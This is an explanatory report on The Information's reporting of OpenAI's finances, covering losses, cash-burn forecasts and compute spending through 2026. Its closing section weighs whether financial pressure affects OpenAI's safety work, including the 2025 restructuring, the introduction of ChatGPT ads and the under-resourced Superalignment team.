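# The Information's reporting on OpenAI's finances, losses and compute spending

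## How did The Information arrive at a $5 billion loss for 2024, and was it right?

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was a private company in 2024 and 2025, so it did not have to publish its accounts. Outsiders have judged its finances largely from documents leaked to journalists. Many of those documents went to The Information, a technology news site whose reporters work from internal papers, OpenAI's disclosures to shareholders and unnamed sources. Most of its articles are behind a paywall, so its figures usually reach the wider public through other outlets' summaries, which do not always agree on the details.

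OpenAI spends more on computing than on anything else. Its compute spending covers training, inference and computing for research. Training produces a model, and OpenAI pays for it before the model earns anything. Inference runs the finished model each time someone uses it, so its cost tends to rise with use. In 2024, OpenAI spent most of its compute money renting capacity from Microsoft, its largest investor.

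### The July 2024 estimate

In July 2024 Amir Efrati and Aaron Holmes wrote in The Information that OpenAI could lose as much as $5 billion that year. They described this as their own analysis of internal financial data and information from people involved in the business. They added that, if they were right, the company would need to raise more cash within about twelve months. The $5 billion figure did not appear in any set of accounts; Efrati and Holmes reached it by adding up three large costs and comparing the total with the revenue they thought likely.

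Inference was the largest cost, at nearly $4 billion, and it had the firmest source. The programmer Simon Willison copied out the relevant passage on his weblog. As Willison (2024) quotes it, one person who knew the servers that OpenAI rented from Microsoft put them at the equivalent of 350,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with about 290,000 of them running ChatGPT. The price, $1.30 per chip per hour, appears in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic lose billions on AI development and operations*. Multiplying the two reproduces the estimate:

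350,000 chips × $1.30 × 8,760 hours in a year ≈ $3.99 billion

This assumes that OpenAI paid for every chip in every hour of the year and that the cluster never changed size. Krietzberg's *OpenAI is on track to lose $5 billion this year* describes the figure as OpenAI's rate of spending as of March. The result also depends heavily on the discount. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives OpenAI's price as $10.30 an hour for an eight-chip server, when Microsoft's lowest public price was $13.64. At the public price, the same cluster would have cost about $5.2 billion.

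The figure for training was less firm. A person with knowledge of the costs said that OpenAI had planned to spend $800 million on training in 2024, including payments for data, but had then sped up its training and spent considerably more. Summaries of the report disagree about who supplied the higher figure of $3 billion. In Krietzberg's, the reporters estimated that the bill could reach that amount, whereas DeepLearning.AI's attributes the figure to the person who knew the costs. Krietzberg's summary is more detailed, and it suggests that the source said spending had exceeded the plan but didn't say by how much.

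Efrati and Holmes had little information about staff costs and called their figure of $1.5 billion a "guesstimate". It was meant to include pay in shares. OpenAI had projected a workforce cost of $500 million for 2023, when it doubled its headcount to 800. By July 2024 it employed about 1,500 people and was advertising nearly 200 more jobs.

The three costs totaled $8.5 billion. Annualized revenue, which is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was $3.4 billion in June. For 2024 as a whole, the reporters estimated revenue of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion, depending on sales in the second half, which implies a loss of $4 billion to $5 billion. The headline gave the larger loss, qualified with "could".

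### The same loss from different parts

That autumn, documents OpenAI had sent to prospective investors reached the press. *OpenAI Is Growing Fast and Burning Through Piles of Money* (Isaac and Griffith, 2024) reported in the New York Times that the company expected revenue of about $3.7 billion and a loss of roughly $5 billion for 2024. *OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) noted that CNBC had separately confirmed both numbers.

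This $5 billion figure also came from an analysis, so it supports the July article less strongly than it seems to. A financial professional who had read the documents calculated it, and Isaac and Griffith warned that the documents did not clearly explain how much money OpenAI was losing. The figure also left out stock compensation, which is pay that staff receive in shares. Stock compensation counts as a cost because it gives employees part of the company, but it uses no cash.

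In October, The Information published a fuller breakdown in *OpenAI Projections Imply Losses Tripling to $14 Billion in 2026* (Weinberg, 2024). TheWrap's *Four Truths About OpenAI’s Wild Financial Position* includes the breakdown's 2024 figures, which differ from the July sum in almost every line except the total.

| 2024, in billions of dollars | July estimate | Autumn investor documents |
|---|---|---|
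| Inference | nearly 4 | about 2 |
| Training | up to 3, with data | about 3 |
| Data | within training | 0.5 |
| Staff | about 1.5, with some stock | 0.7, salaries |
| Payout to Microsoft | – | 0.7 |
| Everything else (the remainder) | – | about 2 |
| Revenue | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3.7 to 4 |
| Loss | 4 to 5 | about 5 |

The estimate for inference halved between July and the autumn, but the loss stayed the same because the autumn figures included other costs. These were the payout to Microsoft and a remainder of about $2 billion, roughly half of which may be the $1 billion of research computing that Epoch AI, a research institute, lists for 2024. The agreement between the two loss figures is therefore partly luck, because in July Efrati and Holmes had apparently overestimated inference and had left out other costs of about the same size.

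The difference over inference may be partly due to how OpenAI paid for it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI investors face high risks, internal forecasts show*, Microsoft apparently offset some of the cloud bill with credits, investing in OpenAI partly by giving it computing. A source who estimates the cost by multiplying the number of chips by a price will not see such credits.

The October documents also showed that OpenAI burned far less cash than it lost in the first half of 2024. OpenAI calculated a net loss of $3 billion for the period (Li, 2024, *OpenAI Said to See Losses Triple to $14 Billion in 2026*). According to Raines, in *OpenAI is in the business of making OpenAI employees rich*, half of that was stock compensation, which at $1.5 billion was about as much as the company's revenue for the period. Cash burn, the amount by which cash going out exceeds cash coming in, excluding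 new funding, was only $340 million.

Efrati and Holmes were right to warn that OpenAI would need money within a year, and if anything they understated how soon. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in early October, less than three months after the article. Before that round it had $1 billion left, which would have lasted about eighteen months at the rate it burned cash in the first half of the year. But a table from The Information that The Decoder reproduced in 2025 lists cash burn of about $2 billion for all of 2024, so OpenAI burned more than $1.6 billion in the second half. Without new funding, it would probably have run short by the end of the year unless it had cut its spending.

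### The audited accounts

The figures discussed so far come from forecasts and analyses. In June 2026 the independent journalist Ed Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). People familiar with the matter confirmed them for the Financial Times' *OpenAI spending hit $34bn last year ahead of planned IPO*. OpenAI declined to comment. In *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, Garfinkle (2026) reserved judgment on leaked numbers because final versions would come with a stock market listing. That caution is reasonable, but an audited statement that two newsrooms have checked is still much better evidence than a forecast prepared for investors.

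| In billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Total costs | 12.48 | 34.0 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |
| Net loss before assignment to other owners | 8.84 | 60.35 |
| Losses assigned to other owners | 3.74 | 21.82 |
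| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | 5.09 | 38.53 |

The bottom line for 2024, a loss of $5.09 billion, is very close to the July estimate, but the two numbers measure different things. All the costs of running the business, including pay in shares, exceeded revenue by $8.78 billion, which is the operating loss. Interest and other small items brought the loss to $8.84 billion. OpenAI then assigned $3.74 billion of that to what the accounts call "noncontrolling members capital", and the remainder is the bottom line, the net loss attributable to OpenAI.

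Zitron found this step unclear and declined to speculate about it. A parent organisation that controls a business without owning all of it includes the business's whole loss in its accounts, then assigns a share to the other owners. In 2024 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's commercial arm and outside investors held claims on the profits, so such a line would be expected, although Zitron's report of the accounts doesn't identify the other owners. Assigning them a share of the loss doesn't reduce the total. Efrati and Holmes made no such deduction. They subtracted costs from revenue, so the comparable audited figure is the operating loss, which exceeds their upper figure by nearly $3.8 billion.

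Stock compensation accounts for most of that gap. In the summer of 2025, Sri Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI had told investors its stock compensation had risen more than fivefold in the previous year, to $4.4 billion, or 119% of revenue. That percentage matches 2024 revenue of $3.7 billion. Without stock compensation, the operating loss was about $4.4 billion, which is within the July range and somewhat below the $5 billion in the autumn documents. Total costs without stock compensation were about $8.1 billion, compared with the $8.5 billion that Efrati and Holmes had added up.

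This subtraction combines a figure given to investors with one from the accounts, and Zitron did not publish an audited figure for stock compensation that could be used to check it. The result should be accurate to within a few hundred million dollars, which is close enough to show where the estimate went wrong. Efrati and Holmes allowed $1.5 billion for salaries and stock compensation together over the whole year, but OpenAI recorded that much in stock compensation alone by the end of June. In the second half, stock compensation nearly doubled, to about $2.9 billion. Their estimate was therefore roughly right for the loss before stock compensation, but much too low for the full loss, which they had set out to measure.

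A better staff figure would have produced a loss of around $8 billion, much nearer the operating loss, but hardly anyone outside the company could have known that figure in July 2024. The reporters cared most about when OpenAI would need money, and leaving out most of the stock pay did little harm there because shares cost no cash.

### Which inference figure was right?

The accounts narrow the disagreement over inference but do not settle it. Cost of revenue, the direct cost of serving customers, is mainly inference for OpenAI. In 2024 it was $2.65 billion, well below the nearly $4 billion in the July sum and not far above the $2 billion in the investor documents. That put the gross margin, the share of revenue left after this cost, at about 28%, compared with 41% in the investor documents. Those documents either included fewer costs under this heading or relied on a forecast that was too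 optimistic.

One piece of contrary evidence is a set of leaked figures for OpenAI's inference spending on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which Zitron published in November 2025 in *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*. According to TechStory, the figures were roughly $3.8 billion for 2024, almost exactly what Efrati and Holmes had calculated from the chips, and about $8.65 billion for the first nine months of 2025. The 2025 figure exceeds the audited cost of revenue for the whole year, which was $7.5 billion.

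Both sets of figures can be correct if OpenAI books part of its inference under a heading other than cost of revenue. Of the $17.2 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft for services in 2025, only $6.05 billion fell under cost of revenue. Another $10.59 billion fell under research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly training, and $527 million under sales and marketing. OpenAI could plausibly book the cost of running models for researchers, or for people who use ChatGPT without paying, under either of those two headings.

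Pixel Envy's blog post *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, however, points out that Zitron had used the leaked Azure figures to accuse OpenAI of inflating its sales, and that the audited revenue Zitron later obtained contradicts the accusation. This undermines his inference about revenue but doesn't refute the spending figures, though it leaves less confidence in how to interpret them. The July inference figure may therefore have been a fair measure of the computing OpenAI used but a poor guide to what its accountants would later call the cost of serving customers.

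The $3 billion for training is even harder to check. Research and development came to $7.81 billion in 2024, but that total also includes research computing, researchers' salaries and presumably a large part of the stock compensation.

### Three losses for 2025

The Information has a strong record on OpenAI's revenue. Stephanie Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported there that OpenAI had taken in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, some 16% more than in all of 2024, which implies $3.7 billion for 2024 and matches the audited figure. According to The Decoder, The Information also reported revenue of $13.1 billion for all of 2025, months before the audited figure of $13.07 billion leaked. Losses are less clear-cut, because three figures are in circulation for 2025 and all of them can be defended.

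The operating loss was $20.92 billion, about 2.4 times the 2024 loss, but it shrank relative to revenue. Edwards (2026), in *OpenAI's financials have leaked*, calculated that it fell from $2.37 to $1.60 per dollar of revenue. Edwards describes these figures as what OpenAI spent to earn a dollar, but they are what it lost. OpenAI spent $3.37 and then $2.60 per dollar of revenue.

The net loss attributable to OpenAI in 2025 was $38.53 billion, nearly eight times the figure for 2024, and this comparison made the headlines. Most of the increase comes from a $41.55 billion charge unrelated to running the company. Until OpenAI restructured late in 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into shares, rather than ordinary shares. American accounting rules treat such rights as a debt, which the company has to revalue whenever its own worth changes. If an investor pays $1 billion for a right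 that is worth $4 billion a year later, the company shows a debt of $4 billion and records the $3 billion rise as a loss, although it has paid out no money. The charge was so large because OpenAI's valuation rose steeply in 2025.

Adding the charge to the operating loss gives $62.47 billion. Interest income and other small items reduced that to $60.35 billion. OpenAI then assigned $17.87 billion to the same noncontrolling members as in 2024 and $3.95 billion to holders of "redeemable noncontrolling interests", which left the $38.53 billion. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the charge was roughly $30 billion and was not expected to recur after the restructuring. Neither the newspaper nor Zitron reconciled that figure with the $41.55 billion in the accounts.

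The same person supplied the smallest of the three figures, a loss of $8 billion, which excludes the revaluation charge, stock compensation, Microsoft's computing credits and other non-cash costs. The operating loss is about $12.9 billion larger, even though it also excludes the revaluation charge. Stock compensation probably accounts for about $6 billion of the difference. Newser's *OpenAI Showers Workers With Record $1.5M Stock Packages* (2025) summarises a Wall Street Journal analysis that found an average of $1.5 million each for about 4,000 employees, and OpenAI's own projection of 45% of revenue gives nearly the same total. The remaining $7 billion or so would be Microsoft's credits and other items, which the Financial Times did not break down.

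$8 billion is a sensible estimate of the cash OpenAI consumed, and it is close to the cash burn of more than $8 billion that the company was forecasting for 2025 that autumn. But it understates what the business costs to run because it leaves out computing paid for with credits. Once those credits ran out, the company would have to find the money elsewhere.

Some of the coverage missed this distinction. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) puts the loss at about $8 billion excluding the one-time accounting adjustment. Subtracting that $41.55 billion adjustment from the full net loss of $60.35 billion leaves $18.8 billion. The loss falls by the other $10.8 billion only if one also excludes the shares OpenAI gave its staff and the computing it received from Microsoft.

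## How did the forecasts of losses and compute spending change up to December 2026?

Weinberg's October 2024 article, which Siegler quotes at length in *OpenAI Must Scale a Massive Money Mountain*, described what OpenAI expected for the rest of the decade. Losses could reach $14 billion in 2026, nearly three times the loss expected for 2024, and would total $44 billion from 2023 to 2028. OpenAI would then make a $14 billion profit in 2029, when it hoped for $100 billion in revenue. The loss and profit figures came from an analysis of data in OpenAI's documents and exclude stock compensation.

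OpenAI expected to spend more than $200 billion by the end of the decade, with 60% to 80% of each year's spending on training or running models. That implies very roughly $120 billion to $160 billion in compute spending. It expected to spend nearly $10 billion on training in 2026. By February 2026, OpenAI had raised its training plan for that year to $32 billion and its compute plan through 2030 to $665 billion.

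Siegler also notes that OpenAI projected a profit for 2026, apparently by spreading the cost of training over several years. The company would still have to pay for training up front, so cash burn is a better guide to how much it needs to raise.

### Cash burn, year by year

Most of the forecasts that The Information published from 2025 on are of cash burn. They aren't directly comparable with the earlier $14 billion figure, because a loss before stock compensation can include computing paid for with credits rather than cash. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* reproduces three successive versions. Minus signs mark cash burn, and the totals are sums of the yearly figures.

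| Billions of dollars | Early 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2025 | −7 | −9 | −8 |
| 2026 | −8 | −17 | −25 |
| 2027 | −20 | −35 | −57 |
| 2028 | −11 | −47 | −85 |
| 2029 | +12 | −8 | −51 |
| 2030 | +41 | +38 | +39 |
| Total, 2025 to 2029 | −34 | −116 | −226 |
| Total, 2025 to 2030 | +7 | −78 | −187 |

The yearly figures agree with the headlines. In the autumn of 2025, Muppidi reported in The Information that OpenAI would burn $115 billion from 2025 through 2029, about $80 billion more than it had previously expected. The table gives $116 billion and an increase of $82 billion, which is within rounding. Early in 2026, Muppidi and Palazzolo reported there that OpenAI would burn $111 billion more through 2030 than in the autumn forecast. Expected burn for 2026 to 2029 rose by the same amount, from $107 billion to $218 billion. Including 2030, when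 both forecasts show a surplus, changes the difference by only $1 billion.

OpenAI's forecast for 2030 hardly changed, but its forecasts for nearly every earlier year got much worse. In early 2025 the company expected its cash flow to turn positive in 2029, and expected to recover all the cash it had burned since 2025 by the end of 2030. A year later it expected to burn $51 billion in 2029 and then have positive cash flow of $39 billion in 2030, an improvement of $90 billion in one year. That improvement could happen if revenue kept growing while spending on training leveled off, but the 2030 forecast deserves more suspicion than those for nearer years.

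### The jump to $45 billion

The forecast for cash burn in 2026 rose from $8 billion to $17 billion, and then to $25 billion in February. On 1 December 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) put it at $45 billion, about 80% higher than in February. Phoebe Liu, Jemima McEvoy and Valida Pau, who wrote the article, relied on people familiar with OpenAI's finances. Eleven months of the year had passed, so their figure was closer to an estimate of actual cash burn than to a forecast, but no audited accounts yet covered the period.

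The same article gave forecast cash burn of $40 billion for 2027, down from $57 billion in February. Expected burn for the two years together barely changed, rising from $82 billion to $85 billion. OpenAI's revenue forecasts had also risen, so the change may reflect more than spending being brought forward. In February it expected revenue of $30 billion in 2026 and about $62 billion in 2027. By December it expected $35 billion and then about $105 billion, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

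Adding revenue to cash burn gives a rough estimate of OpenAI's planned cash spending, although customers do not always pay in the period when revenue is recorded. On that measure, planned spending rose by about $25 billion for each year, from about $55 billion to $80 billion for 2026 and from about $119 billion to $145 billion for 2027. The cash burn forecast for 2027 improved only because OpenAI expected its revenue to triple, which would be faster growth than it expected for 2026, and from a much larger base.

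In September, the Financial Times had reported a still larger figure from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. According to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026), the presentation showed negative free cash flow of $278 billion for 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is normally the cash a business generates after paying for long-lived assets such as buildings and equipment. The February forecast implies a net burn of $179 billion for the same five years, nearly $100 billion less.

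Some of that gap may come from different definitions. "Cash burn" often means negative free cash flow, but some companies quote it before capital spending, and a figure that left out data centers or chips would be lower. An earlier projection, from May, put negative free cash flow at about $305 billion, so if OpenAI used the same definition throughout, its outlook worsened sharply in the spring and then recovered a little. Much of the deterioration is probably real, since OpenAI's compute plans were growing over the same months.

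In February, OpenAI publicly gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion by 2030, while the leaked forecasts showed $665 billion. *OpenAI烧钱速度失控* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, cites The Information for a plan of about $750 billion that OpenAI showed investors earlier in 2026. The July presentation gave $856 billion. Stan warns that this last figure covers "infrastructure" as well as computing, so the 43% increase from February's $600 billion may be partly due to counting more kinds of spending.

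Stan attributes the combination of higher compute spending and lower cash burn to partners financing much of the construction. This is plausible, but partners expect to recover their money, and higher expected sales would also reduce burn. The 2030 revenue lines that The Decoder lists from the February forecast total about $283 billion, while the July presentation gave $350 billion. If those lines are complete, the extra revenue in 2030 alone is more than twice the $27 billion improvement between May and July.

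### Why the forecasts rose

The revisions came from costs rising faster than revenue, not from weak sales. OpenAI's 2025 revenue beat the company's forecast by $100 million, and early in 2026 it raised its revenue projections through 2030 by about 27%.

One of those costs, inference, quadrupled in 2025, according to The Decoder. Demand for ChatGPT and for the service developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own products exceeded expectations, and the company had to buy more expensive capacity at short notice. The audited cost of serving customers did not quite triple, so the quadrupling fits better if it is measured from the lower 2024 figure in the investor documents.

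Training is a much larger part of the long-range plan, accounting for nearly $440 billion of the $665 billion through 2030, or about two-thirds. In the February forecast, OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027, slightly more than its expected revenue in each year. If it paid for all that training in cash and could drop it without losing any sales, it would take in $7 billion or $8 billion more than it spent in each of those years. The second condition is unrealistic, because customers could move to a competitor with better models. Still, the calculation shows how much the cash burn depends on training spending, which OpenAI can revise. Siegler observed in 2024 that the company could reduce its compute spending or might have to increase it.

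The increase in late 2026 also had other causes. *AI丨OpenAI據報預計今年燒錢速度加快至450億美元* (2026), from the Hong Kong financial newspaper 信報財經新聞, links the faster spending to competition with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and mentions a custom chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device in development. 金融界 adds the computing needed for the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT without paying. Neither report breaks down the additional $20 billion by cause. Hardware could not have paid for itself by late 2026, because the February forecast included only $100 million of revenue from hardware and other new products that year, and the first device was not due before spring 2027.

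### Early results were a poor guide

Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg reported in The Information that OpenAI burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025. That was well under half of the $7 billion it had forecast for the full year in early 2025. OpenAI burned about $8 billion over the full year, which implies about $5.5 billion in the second half. The total was about $1 billion above the early forecast and $1 billion below the autumn forecast.

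The first quarter of 2026 looked even better against the forecast. Reuters' *OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in first quarter of 2026, The Information reports* (2026) also reports quarterly revenue of $5.7 billion and cites documents that OpenAI had shared with shareholders, though Reuters could not immediately verify them. At $3.7 billion a quarter, OpenAI would have burned just under $15 billion in the year, far less than the $25 billion it had forecast. To reach $45 billion, it would have to burn an average of nearly $14 billion in each remaining quarter.

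OpenAI also burned much more cash in the second half of 2024 than in the first. Its compute bill grows during the year as it adds capacity, so multiplying an early quarter by four usually underestimates the annual total. In June 2026, this method would have produced a third of the figure that The Information reported in December.

### What the compute buys

Most of the planned training spending is for work other than the large runs that produce a new model. Epoch AI reconstructed OpenAI's compute spending for 2024 from the leaked investor figures. OpenAI was spreading the cost of research computing over "multiple years", which Epoch AI assumed meant two, so it doubled the $1 billion listed for 2024. It then added the $3 billion for training, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it distinguishes training from research, for a total of about $5 billion for research and development.

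Epoch AI next estimated how much of the $5 billion went on final training runs, the ones that directly produced the versions OpenAI released. It counted models released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 through the first quarter of 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For GPT-4.5 it had evidence about the hardware, including satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Arizona. Its ranges were 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. A run near the middle of these ranges would have cost about $350 million:

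60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $346 million

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted that number into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a later Epoch AI study, set out this kind of conversion:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

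The final runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models.

Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by applying the method to two much smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their research computing when they went public. Final runs took 9.6% of the research and development compute budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, which would leave a larger share for final runs. MiniMax's share fits that idea, but Z.ai's is only slightly higher than OpenAI's. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the estimates have wide margins of error.

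The OpenAI estimate also has weaknesses. The investor documents were from September 2024 and included a projection for the last quarter, and the two-year assumption is a guess that changes the total by $1 billion. The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs, so final runs probably accounted for more than a tenth of the computation.

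If final runs took the same share in 2026 as in 2024, they would account for only about $3 billion of the $32 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on training. There is no published evidence that the share stayed the same.

### Three misreadings

The $665 billion figure is what OpenAI expected to spend on training and running its models through 2030, before counting any revenue. In the same forecast, net cash burn from 2025 through 2030 was $187 billion. The compute total is easy to mistake for burn because The Information's opening paragraphs gave it in the same sentence as the increase in burn. Reporting it as burn overstates the money OpenAI needs from investors and lenders by a factor of more than three.

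Old forecasts have also been reported as new. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* attributes its figures to "a new report from The Information", but they are from October 2024: the $14 billion loss, the $44 billion total, the $200 billion of spending and the $340 million of cash burned in half a year. The article refers to Nvidia's 2025 revenue in the past tense and places 2029 "about four years" away, so it must date from 2025 or early 2026. It also presents the revenue of about $4 billion that OpenAI had expected for 2024 as an estimate for 2025, when the company actually took in more than three times as much. It doesn't mention the later forecasts, which had replaced the old one by early 2025.

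The most widely repeated error concerned annualized revenue. It first appeared on 29 September 2026 in Axios, an American news site, where Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October the Financial Times put the end-of-September figure at nearly $50 billion. Mills (2026) corrected the number the same day in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*.

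Mills attributed the difference to how the two companies record sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with American accounting rules. Investors wanted to compare the two companies, so someone recalculated OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, and the result circulated as if it were OpenAI's own figure.

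*OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) traces conflicting accounts of where the $70 billion figure came from. The Financial Times attributed it to OpenAI's investors, and a source told CNN that it had not come from the company. But Reuters reported that OpenAI had indicated the figure to investors at an event. The Information's source attributed it to a single investor, who made an estimate after Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said that annualized revenue had grown 70% during the quarter.

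The Information's version suggests a simpler mistake. Bloomberg and The Information had earlier reported annualized revenue of more than $40 billion in mid-August. That figure included income from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI had stopped receiving that income around April. Increasing $40 billion by 70% gives $68 billion. An investor who did that would have started from a figure that was too high and counted part of the quarter's growth twice. This is conjecture, but the match is closer than one would expect by chance.

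Actual revenue for the quarter, about $10 billion, supports the correction. Steady growth of 70% over the three months would have produced slightly less than that if annualized revenue ended at $50 billion, and nearly $14 billion if it ended at $70 billion.

On 9 October Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected its annualized revenue to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, the same figure that had been wrong for September. This forecast doesn't fit neatly with the company's expectation of $35 billion in revenue for 2026. 金融界 derives fourth-quarter revenue of nearly $13 billion from that expectation, whereas steady growth in annualized revenue from $50 billion to $70 billion would bring in about $15 billion over the quarter.

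## Do OpenAI's losses put pressure on its safety work?

By its own forecasts, OpenAI will need outside money every year through 2029. Some critics believe that this need weakens its safety work, which includes testing models before release, monitoring what they do, and researching how to control more capable systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI spends more than it earns, so it has to keep raising money.
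2. Investors want growth and ordinary shares, so OpenAI changes its structure to suit them.
3. To show growth, OpenAI releases products faster and accepts sources of revenue it had resisted.
4. Safety work therefore gets less time, fewer staff or less computing.

OpenAI's own statements support the claims about raising money and changing its structure. The claim that its losses put pressure on its safety work is much harder to establish, because safety work can suffer for other reasons.

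### Money and the corporate structure

In TheWrap, Alex Kantrowitz used The Information's October 2024 figures only for the first step of this argument. He reasoned that with losses that large, OpenAI would have to raise money again soon, possibly in 2025. CSET, a technology policy research center at Georgetown University, discussed OpenAI's loss alongside its new funding, its promised restructuring and a series of departures, but took the loss figure from the New York Times.

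The $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024 valued OpenAI at $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reports that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't finish changing to a for-profit structure within two years. This condition is unusually direct evidence of what investors wanted, because it let them reclaim money that OpenAI, which was running at a loss, would largely have spent by then. OpenAI denied that it was giving safety a lower priority.

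OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a commercial arm that the nonprofit controlled and that capped investors' profits. In a December 2024 post arguing for a new structure, OpenAI (2024) wrote that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those financing the company. Fortune (2024) noted that the post mentioned capital and investors as often as artificial general intelligence (AGI), the very capable kind of AI that OpenAI exists to build.

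The same post describes an earlier time when the need for capital changed what OpenAI did. By 2020, it had to show that its technology could earn revenue before it could raise more money, so it built its first product. OpenAI says this benefited safety, because the product taught it how much real-world safety differed from what it had expected in the lab.

Still, the losses are partly a choice, because OpenAI needs so much money mainly to train better models quickly. An equally ambitious company with a rich parent might face less pressure from investors but be in just as much of a hurry.

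### What the 2025 conversion changed

OpenAI completed the conversion on 28 October 2025. This removed the cap on profits and made its commercial arm a public benefit corporation, a company with ordinary shares that must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) stressed that the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, remained in control and held a stake worth about $130 billion. OpenAI had proposed a weaker role for the nonprofit in December 2024, when it planned for the new corporation to control the business while the nonprofit ran charitable projects.

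The change followed nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates critical of the conversion, called the result a major loss for the public but considered one concession crucial. It requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can also delay or stop a model's release.

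Under this rule, a director who cut safety testing to please investors would be breaking the company's charter, so on paper the argument fails at its last step. There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs it, testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to two models and had delayed others by asking for more information. He added that the company had not pushed back.

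The committee's independence is more doubtful. As of September 2026, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Not For Private Gain counted six of the ten as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, and there was no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) observed that the board's newer members were pressing the company harder for investor returns. The rule is also hard to enforce because it governs directors' reasons, which outsiders can rarely see, and because OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security decision.

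### Advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT, the clearest example of the company accepting a source of revenue it had resisted. Landymore (2026) recounts in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier called the idea "unsettling" and a "last resort". Landymore describes the change as the betrayal of a core promise. But "last resort" allows for advertising if the company needs the money badly enough, so the reversal fits the argument about losses quite well.

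The advertisements have so far done little to reduce those losses. They reached $100 million in annualized revenue within two months, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*, and by August OpenAI was on course for $1 billion a year in ad revenue. That is about $250 million a quarter, compared with an operating loss of more than $10.9 billion in the third quarter.

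Advertising matters for safety because a service that sells advertisements earns more when people use it for longer, which gives its owner a reason to build models that hold attention, even when this is bad for the user. Zoë Hitzig, an OpenAI researcher, resigned in the month the advertisements began and published a New York Times essay whose title accused the company of repeating Facebook's mistakes. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that researchers also left Anthropic that week, although Anthropic had mocked OpenAI's advertisements in Super Bowl commercials. Advertising therefore can't explain all the unease among researchers at the time, and the incentive to hold attention doesn't prove that OpenAI has trained its models to do so.

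### The promise of a fifth of compute

The most concrete evidence that safety research lacked resources comes from 2023 and 2024. In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned.

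*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the safety team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever never received anything close to that share, according to six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more capacity in between, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. When Leike resigned, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They favored testing models already in development over theoretical work on future ones.

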